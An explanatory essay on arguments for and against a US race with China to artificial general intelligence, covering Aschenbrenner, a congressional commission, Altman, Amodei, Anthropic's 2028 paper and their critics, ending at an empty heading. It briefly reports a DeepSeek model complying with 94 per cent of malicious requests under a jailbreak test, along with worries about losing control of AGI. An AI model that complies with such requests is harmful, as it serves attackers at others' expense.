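# The Case for a US Race to AGI Ahead of China, and Its Critics

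## Aschenbrenner's argument and the call for a Manhattan Project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Since 2024, some American researchers, officials and company heads have argued that the United States should reach one or both well before China does. Critics reply that such a race creates a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make a rival feel threatened and respond, leaving both less secure.

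The best-known version of the case is *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He was an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He says OpenAI dismissed him that spring (Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

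The case reached Congress that November, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a crash programme to build AGI its top recommendation. Congress created the bipartisan, twelve-member commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Its annual reports are advisory, and Congress is free to ignore their recommendations.

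### Five premises

Aschenbrenner writes as an essayist, but the argument comes apart into premises fairly easily:

1. Whoever leads on superintelligence will hold a decisive advantage, a military or economic lead large enough to overpower any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
2. China can compete, by building more power and chips and by stealing American algorithms or finished models.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could make their rule permanent.
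4. A treaty would be unstable, because breaking out of it is easy and pays too well.
5. A lead of two years, unlike one of two months, leaves time to slow down for safety, and the US can offer China a deal once it is clearly winning.

The conclusion is that the United States must win, and by a wide margin.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the decisive advantage is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology: guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights.

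Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientist, would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the gap between the coalition and Iraq. He thinks even a few months might be enough if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research.

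Unlike Iraq, though, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an arsenal before it was fired, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These are conjectures about engineering, and no evidence as solid as the Gulf War figures supports them. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but holds that the advantage requires no "godlike advances".

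In 2024, Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as at best level with the second tier of American labs. He did not claim that Beijing was racing to AGI, but argued that it would have a clear path "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognised the technology's importance. Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he judged two to three times worse value than Nvidia's but good enough. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of Nvidia's price for a chip, and chips for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would add at most about a quarter to the total bill.

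Aschenbrenner considers electricity more important than chips. He expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner also worries about theft. He credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and thinks the Western lead in them could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call, and he considered security at the American labs so poor that China could steal them at will. He thinks the theft of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a finished model) would be even worse, because with a copy of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, finish first.

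The third premise concerns why it matters who wins. Dictators have always needed other people to enforce their orders, and those people can rebel. A robot army and police force that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove the danger of coups and uprisings, while AI systems watched every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says his worry goes beyond a belief that American values are better. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants to keep the institutions that let societies experiment and correct their errors. He accepts that this reasoning applies to anyone who gains this kind of power, including Americans, and thinks the head of a private AI lab could plausibly overthrow the US government.

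Aschenbrenner uses the Cold War to distinguish stable arms control treaties from unstable ones. The arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. Treaties are unstable when arsenals are close to zero or technology is changing rapidly, because a small amount of cheating can then let one side overpower everyone else. He puts AI in the unstable class, since a few months' head start might be decisive. How easily a country could break out of an AI treaty depends partly on what inspectors could see, and the 100-gigawatt cluster he projects would be hard to hide, which weakens his case. A government might still achieve the kind of breakout his argument needs by building a cluster openly for permitted uses and then turning it over to automated AI research.

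Aschenbrenner's last premise is that a large lead would give the United States time for safety work and leverage to negotiate with China. He imagines that the leading country might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or divert a large share of its computing power to making the systems trustworthy. A country two years ahead could do this and still be eighteen months ahead. A country two months ahead would lose its lead, so he expects it would press on instead. It is uncertain whether a country with a long lead would use it for safety. Once China can see that it will not win, the United States would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and a ban on further superintelligence projects. He models this on the US offer of help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for nonproliferation.

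### How the premises hang together

Almost all of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on superintelligence giving a decisive military advantage. If it gave only an ordinary one, a country that broke a treaty would gain little, so treaties would look much more workable. China would also have less reason to accept terms from the winner of the race.

The fear of permanent dictatorship does not depend on a decisive advantage, since it concerns a ruler's power at home. But that fear alone does not support a race. An American victory would not stop the Communist Party from entrenching itself inside China, and the deal Aschenbrenner proposes guarantees noninterference there. Winning is supposed to prevent a dictatorship that spreads outward, and that argument holds only if the decisive advantage is real.

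The argument also requires China to be strong enough to compete, since otherwise there would be no hurry, but not able to steal everything, since then the US would have no lead to use for safety work. Aschenbrenner's solution is to lock down the American labs at once, which is why the essay treats security as more urgent than speed. A reader who accepted all five premises but thought the labs impossible to secure should reach a quite different conclusion, because racing ahead would then mostly help China.

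Aschenbrenner himself points out the most awkward problem for his argument, which is that a bigger prize for coming first gives whoever is second a stronger reason to attack before it is too late. He writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". A footnote explains that each side will want to disable the other's superintelligence clusters before they produce missile defences or drone swarms that settle the contest for good. He sees "a real chance" that this will happen during a world war.

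This is a severe security dilemma, and it arises within the strongest statement of the case for racing. The offer to China is partly meant to defuse it by giving the losing side a better option than a last-ditch attack. But the US would make the offer only when it was clearly winning, which is also when a strike would seem most urgent to Beijing. The power that let the US dictate terms would also let it break them later. Aschenbrenner proposes that the US commit not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that sign up, but he doesn't say what would make them believe that commitment.

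### The Project

Aschenbrenner does not expect private companies to run this race to the end. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. He insists that this claim is descriptive. He argues that once officials understand what superintelligence is, they will not leave it to a start-up, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

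Aschenbrenner's project need not be literal nationalisation, though Dubach describes it as the largest in American peacetime history. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the AI labs and the government might form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing to merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join a pact like the one Churchill and Roosevelt made to pool their nuclear work.

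Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a government project are mostly about control. He doubts that any private firm can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. He also wants a chain of command that answers to elected officials, and someone able to decide, on ambiguous evidence and with China possibly close behind, whether to delay the next training run by three months. He is not confident that a government would do this well, but he thinks leaving it to private firms would be little more than hoping for the best.

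### The Commission's recommendation

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work and stay secure. Five months after the essay, the Commission asked Congress for a similar project.

The commissioners wrote that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They defined AGI as systems that at least match people in every kind of mental work and would also outdo "the sharpest human minds" at any task. They asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with accompanying funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for the secretary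 of defence to assign a "DX Rating" to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders ahead of others.

All twelve members voted to approve the report. Neither of the two requests concerns safety or how to control the system once it exists. The recommendation keeps the race and the money from Aschenbrenner's plan but omits the measures meant to make winning survivable: the locked-down labs, the allied pact and the offer to China.

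Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, explained their thinking to Axios in early 2025. Kuiken thought it critical for the US to be the "first mover" and pictured contracts with AI companies, pointing out that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also worked through industry. Asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and granted that there were "definitely risks along the way". He did not address whether anyone could control it.

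### Was China racing?

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that he had searched its 793 pages for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to a request for comment.

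Lovely complained that the Commission had published no proof that China was racing, despite its staff, its testimony and every reason to publish such proof, but was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. Beijing's public statements pointed to a more modest aim. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of one trillion yuan for the industry, which suggests industrial policy more than a bid for superintelligence. Lovely also found errors that reduce confidence in the Commission's work, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and noted that its definition of AGI sets two different bars, one at human level and one above the best humans. Lovely compared the situation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four, while the United States had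 dozens.

Kuiken came closest to an answer in the Axios interview, when asked about the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly when he says the US should assume a full-scale Chinese effort.

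This argument has some merit, since states do hide weapons programmes and waiting for proof can mean waiting too long. But it is a policy for acting without evidence, so it cannot substitute for the evidence Lovely asked for, and no finding about China could count against it. It is also risky, as the missile-gap comparison shows, because an American crash programme might persuade Beijing to start one. If the worry is surprise, better intelligence on Chinese labs seems a more natural first step.

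The Commission's staff have since moved somewhat closer to Lovely's reading. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a working paper for the Commission, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but explains that in Chinese policy documents the term usually translated as "AGI" means broadly capable AI that is fitted to particular industries and judged by its effect on productivity. On this account, Beijing expects to lead through adoption across the economy rather than through a single breakthrough model. Luong leaves open whether this is a real preference or a way of making do with fewer advanced chips. If it is the latter, a better supply of chips could change the strategy, and Aschenbrenner's "if and when" would remain a possibility.

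### What Washington did with the idea

Congress has not created the programme. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China*, Scissors (2026) warned in November that Republicans faced near-total failure on serious China legislation after two years in control of the government. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) described Congress as unprepared for AI, and Congress and the president as far from a consensus on what the government's role should be. Aschenbrenner had expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and officials to start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. That period has not ended, but there is no sign of the labs merging under federal direction.

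The White House did take up the language of the race, publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Many of the plan's measures would suit Aschenbrenner. According to the hearing charter for the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), they include faster permits for data centres, security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work, and tighter enforcement of export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The plan also calls for research on keeping AI systems under human control and for intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects, a modest response to Kuiken's worry about surprise.

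The plan does not include a government AGI project. It encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This may conflict with Aschenbrenner's advice, since he favoured releasing models that lag the frontier by a couple of years but thought that open-sourcing the most advanced ones would give China superintelligence.

The Commission seems to have dropped the proposal. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, the first of which is a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The list also proposes that Chinese customers rent access to advanced AI chips through the cloud instead of buying them. It still calls for a national technology race, but in quantum computing, with a deadline of 2030. The commissioners write openly that they presume China is racing in that field and probably concealing its best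 work. One recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so it could in principle include a revived AGI programme.

Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI proposal to Axios, were chair and vice chair by the time the Commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), Radio Free Asia's account of the report, mentions no AGI programme, and the AI proposals it describes among the 30 recommendations are defensive. The Commission wants independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings, and it wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not reduce capacity the US needs.

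House leaders have taken a similar position. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the same month recommends building an American alternative to cheap Chinese open-weight models, tracking where the Chinese models are used, and penalising firms that copy American systems. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Aschenbrenner had worried about spies stealing algorithms and weights, but capabilities can also be extracted through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Even a lab with tight security remains exposed to distillation if it sells access to its models.

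## The AI companies' case for a lead by democracies

The heads of two American companies that sell access to AI models, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have also argued for an American lead. They share Aschenbrenner's fear that AI could entrench dictators, but neither asks the government to build AGI. They want private companies to stay ahead while Washington limits the chips China can buy, and they want to bring other countries into an alliance that uses American technology.

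### Altman's two futures

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 essay for the *Washington Post*, Altman writes that either the United States and its allies will spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments will use it to "cement and expand their power", with "no third option". If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expects that they would force foreign companies to hand over user data and might build new cyberweapons.

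Altman asks for four things. He wants industry and government to work together to protect model weights and training data from hackers. He wants far more data centres and power plants, some built with public money, and more trained engineers. He wants a "commercial diplomacy policy" that sets out how the US will apply export controls and which chips, data and code may be kept in data centres abroad. And he wants new international bodies to set norms for AI, with China taking part in the discussion. He suggests modelling them on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. He also suggests a fund to help countries that accept "democratic AI protocols" pay for computing capacity.

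The essay never mentions AGI. Altman compares AI to electricity and the internet, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no third option. Rival countries all have electricity, and leading in it did not let any of them set the terms for everyone else. To show that AI's importance forces a choice between two world orders, Altman would have to argue that it gives the leader something like Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage, and he doesn't.

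### The entente

Amodei proposed a more detailed plan, which he called an "entente" strategy, in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), an essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the plan, quotes its central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This should give the coalition a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one".

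The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of powerful AI for countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

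Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compares his offer to the sharing of civilian nuclear technology, but their terms for China differ. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's coalition exists partly to promote democracy, and he wants its adversaries to take "the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Communist Party could accept limits on its AI projects and stay in power, but it has much less reason to support a coalition whose success would threaten its rule.

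### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American rivals on some tasks at lower cost. Many people wondered whether export controls still served a purpose. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the controls had become more important.

Amodei argued that more efficient training methods do not reduce the demand for chips. If a new method halves the cost of training a model of a given quality, companies spend the same amount and get a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, and he thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them too, since smugglers might hide a billion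 dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

If China got the chips, Amodei predicted a "bipolar world" with powerful AI on both sides. He doubted that the two sides would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He thought this "unipolar world" might last, because AI systems can help build smarter ones. He wrote in a footnote that he wanted to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, but that their people should still share in the benefits for science and medicine.

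Self-improvement alone would not make a lead last. If two countries follow the same path a year apart, faster progress may make the leader's systems far better at any given moment, but the follower still reaches each level a year later. For the lead to last, either something has to slow the follower down, or the leader has to use the year to do something the follower can't undo.

Chip controls might slow the follower. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) explains that more chips allow more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models then take over more of the research. Chip controls slow the follower in this way only if it cannot copy the results. Doing something irreversible would presumably mean using the military edge in the entente plan, and Amodei's DeepSeek essay does not explain how.

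### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic released its paper on May 14, 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company timed the release to coincide with President Trump's visit to China and Congress's debate over chip controls.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts:

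- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or which countries make the best use of AI in business and government
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval

Anthropic's paper ranks intelligence first, but warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. Aschenbrenner's argument leaves little room for this because it depends on who reaches superintelligence first. Anthropic rejects the term "race", but not consistently. The paper describes a "race for compute" (the computing power used to train and run models), and in its preferred future the lead attracts allies, who then extend the lead. It also says that one side can "lock in" its advantage within two years,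 which is much like a finish line.

In mid-2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead in model capability at several months or more, and it wants the lead to reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. It says the gap is narrow because Chinese labs smuggle restricted chips or use them in data centres abroad, and because they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. This explanation is hard to test while those workarounds remain open, because Anthropic can blame them if Chinese labs keep up and credit export controls if the labs fall behind.

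In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the US government closes both channels and American models are one to two years ahead by 2028. A jump in ability like that of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws on its own, would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use that time to secure their networks and set the rules for AI, while Chinese AI firms would find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

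In the scenario it warns against, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China more than makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster. Chinese military hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models hosted in Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic makes three requests of policymakers:

1. Close the loopholes in export controls, including smuggling, offshore data centres and gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
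2. Restrict Chinese labs' access to American models and punish distillation, perhaps with a law that makes clear it is illegal, and help American labs share intelligence about it.
3. Promote exports of American AI hardware and models, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese ones.

Unlike Altman and Aschenbrenner, Anthropic does not ask for stronger defences against the theft of model weights. The omission is odd because a stolen model could immediately erase a two-year lead.

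The export plan also depends on other countries trusting American suppliers. An analysis in Lawfare warns that each time Washington shows it can cut off access, other governments learn that relying on American AI is risky, and the easiest alternatives are Chinese. It reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. People who use a routing service have chosen to look beyond a single supplier, so its traffic may overstate the shift. Anthropic says that large businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones.

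Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that these are the only two futures. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he disputes the claim that a government could field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years". His research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a two-year lead in models matters less, and there is more reason to worry that export controls will push China to build its own chip industry.

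Ding also jokes that AGI is always two years away, and asks why Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 has become 2028. But Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier forecast. Ding's point about adoption is stronger, although he allows that AI able to improve itself might spread faster than electricity did.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic argues that a close contest is bad for safety because companies rush to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese labs already take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly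 malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

These figures describe how careful Chinese labs are, so they do not show that American labs become more careful as their lead over China grows. In Anthropic's preferred future, all the leading labs are American but still compete with one another, so much of the pressure to release early would remain. The argument is stronger when applied to governments. If Congress no longer feared that China would catch up, it would lose its best excuse for not regulating, though it might still decline to regulate for other reasons.

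Ding is not convinced that a large lead makes AI safer either. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams hide their progress from each other. In that model, adding teams increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is high. This result concerns the number of competitors, so it provides little evidence about the size of a lead.

Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and, like Aschenbrenner, expects more from China in such talks when the US is well ahead. But Ding argues that tighter chip controls, which help create that lead, will undermine cooperation, especially if chips turn out to be a good way to verify an agreement. If China used its own chips, checks built into American chips would not cover them.

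### Who profits

All three of Anthropic's requests would help Anthropic. Curbs on distillation protect its product, chip controls hold back its competitors, and export promotion brings it customers. China's official Science and Technology Daily made this accusation within a month in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), adding that Anthropic charges dozens of times more than DeepSeek and fears cheap competition. The newspaper has an obvious interest of its own, but Western critics have similar complaints. Tegmark observes that "scaling quickly" suits companies that want to avoid regulation, and that tobacco and oil companies have also found creative arguments against regulation. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* says Altman's essay hints that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

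Ding worries that many of the people best able to criticise Anthropic's geopolitical claims, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, now work for the company or hope to.

Amodei can point to positions that seem to go against his company's commercial interests. In July 2026 he called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and he has since argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

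Neither reply fully answers the charge. Testing rules would also burden the makers of cheap open-weight models, and Amodei called at the same time for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China produce them. Giving up Chinese customers may help a company win the trust of American officials. Still, a firm that cared only about profit would be unlikely to ask for rules that bind it.

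A better test is whether the argument would persuade someone with no financial stake in it. The case for chip controls passes fairly well, because outsiders can check the underlying claim about Chinese labs' need for compute. The case for export promotion looks more like an ordinary industry request for help with sales.

### What makes a lead democratic

Altman and Amodei write of democracies leading in AI, but private companies make most of the decisions. The philosopher Émile Torres complains in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that these companies never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, but it never did. Torres thinks a popular vote would probably end the enterprise. Survey evidence shows that many Americans are concerned about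 AI, but not that they want to abolish it. In a 2026 Pew study, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei puts AI companies last in a list of actors that might abuse powerful AI, and writes that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?* suggests that they belong at the top. Amodei also wants to arm democracies with AI only "carefully and within limits".

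When the 2028 paper came out, Anthropic was in what Sherwood News called an "existential legal battle" with the US government. The dispute grew out of Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Many people will approve of these limits, but a company set them rather than voters or Congress.

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to sorting countries into democracies and autocracies. It argues that a government can repress its own people without threatening anyone else's, and that the United States is far more aggressive abroad than China. The distinction between repression at home and aggression abroad is sound, but Anthropic also cites some of China's conduct abroad, including hacking foreign governments and companies and exporting surveillance technology to other autocrats. That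 conduct is a reason not to want China to dominate AI, though it doesn't show that the United States would use dominance well.

### How the coalition looks from outside

Current Affairs argues that the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War, and that Amodei leaves a serious gap by not discussing the security dilemma. His plan is for a coalition to gain military superiority and isolate its opponents until they give in, so Chinese planners could feel threatened even if they understood it correctly.

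Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly respond in kind, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In his view, both sides would lose if either built it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark would rather see each country develop "tool AI", which people can control and use to achieve specific goals, as fast as it can. National safety standards would keep AGI off the market until its developers could give quantitative guarantees that it was safe. He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft.

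Amodei and Tegmark agree that people could lose control of AGI, but they disagree about how likely that is and how a race would change the odds. The more likely the winner is to keep control, the more it matters who wins. Anthropic hopes that a long lead would ease some of the pressure and so make keeping control more likely. Tegmark thinks that pursuing a lead makes it less likely because China will speed up too. His objection is strongest if Beijing thinks AGI is worth racing for. Anthropic's plan depends on the US being able to gain a lead that China cannot quickly close.

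## Is the US lead decisive, and is China in the same race?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be two years ahead, and Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. At the end of 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models only three to seven months behind the best American ones, although the gap in computing power was far larger.

### The gap between models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how many days open-weight models are behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

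That number depends on the date used. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Measured to that date, the gap was 52 days.

Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares models on an index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leaders in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come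 from only a few tests.

These figures are imperfect measures of the American lead over China. They cover open-weight models, and Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun keeping their best models to themselves. American labs also have models that the public cannot use. Raschka leaves these out and says labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch's cybersecurity index includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, but no index can include a model that a lab has not shared with anyone.

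Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the lead than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

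A short lag can also hide a big difference in ability. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. But in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Most of these omissions suggest that the true lead is longer than three months. But even ten months would fall short of what Anthropic wants, and leads in particular skills have not lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Five months later, the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also good at this. In Anthropic's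 hopeful scenario for 2028, China takes one or two years to match a jump of that size.

### The gap in chips

The United States is much further ahead in chips. Anthropic's 2028 paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) reach about the same figure for 2026 in another Epoch AI analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 6 million, and Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. They think Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030, because export controls keep its manufacturer from buying the machines that make the densest chips.

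This weakens one of Aschenbrenner's arguments. He calculated that China could afford to fill its data centres with inferior chips, but its chip production seems to be a tighter limit than money.

The comparison with Nvidia overstates the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use American chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, or roughly seven to one. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the American advantage could reach about eleven to one, but only if Washington tightens its controls.

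Chinese models are months behind American ones while Chinese chips are years behind, partly because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's use of foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Huawei's entire output for the year is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, according to Somala and Bye's figures. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one is capacity in use and the other is a year's production, but rented American chips may well matter more to Chinese labs than Huawei's do.

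Smuggling adds to China's supply of computing power. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Distillation reduces the computing power a lab needs, because a follower can train on the answers of a model that already works rather than repeat the leader's failed experiments.

Much of America's computing power also goes to serving customers. A country with a tenth of the chips can concentrate them on training one excellent model, but it can't run as many copies. The compute gap may therefore affect test scores less than the amount of work each country can get from its models.

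The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation all at once in November 2026. He expects the American lead to stretch to nine months, which Ahmed (2026) gives as an upper limit in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The crackdown will test Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs stay close because of these workarounds. If it works and the gap is still three or four months at the end of 2027, the workarounds will not explain why the gap is so small.

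### Whether months could be enough

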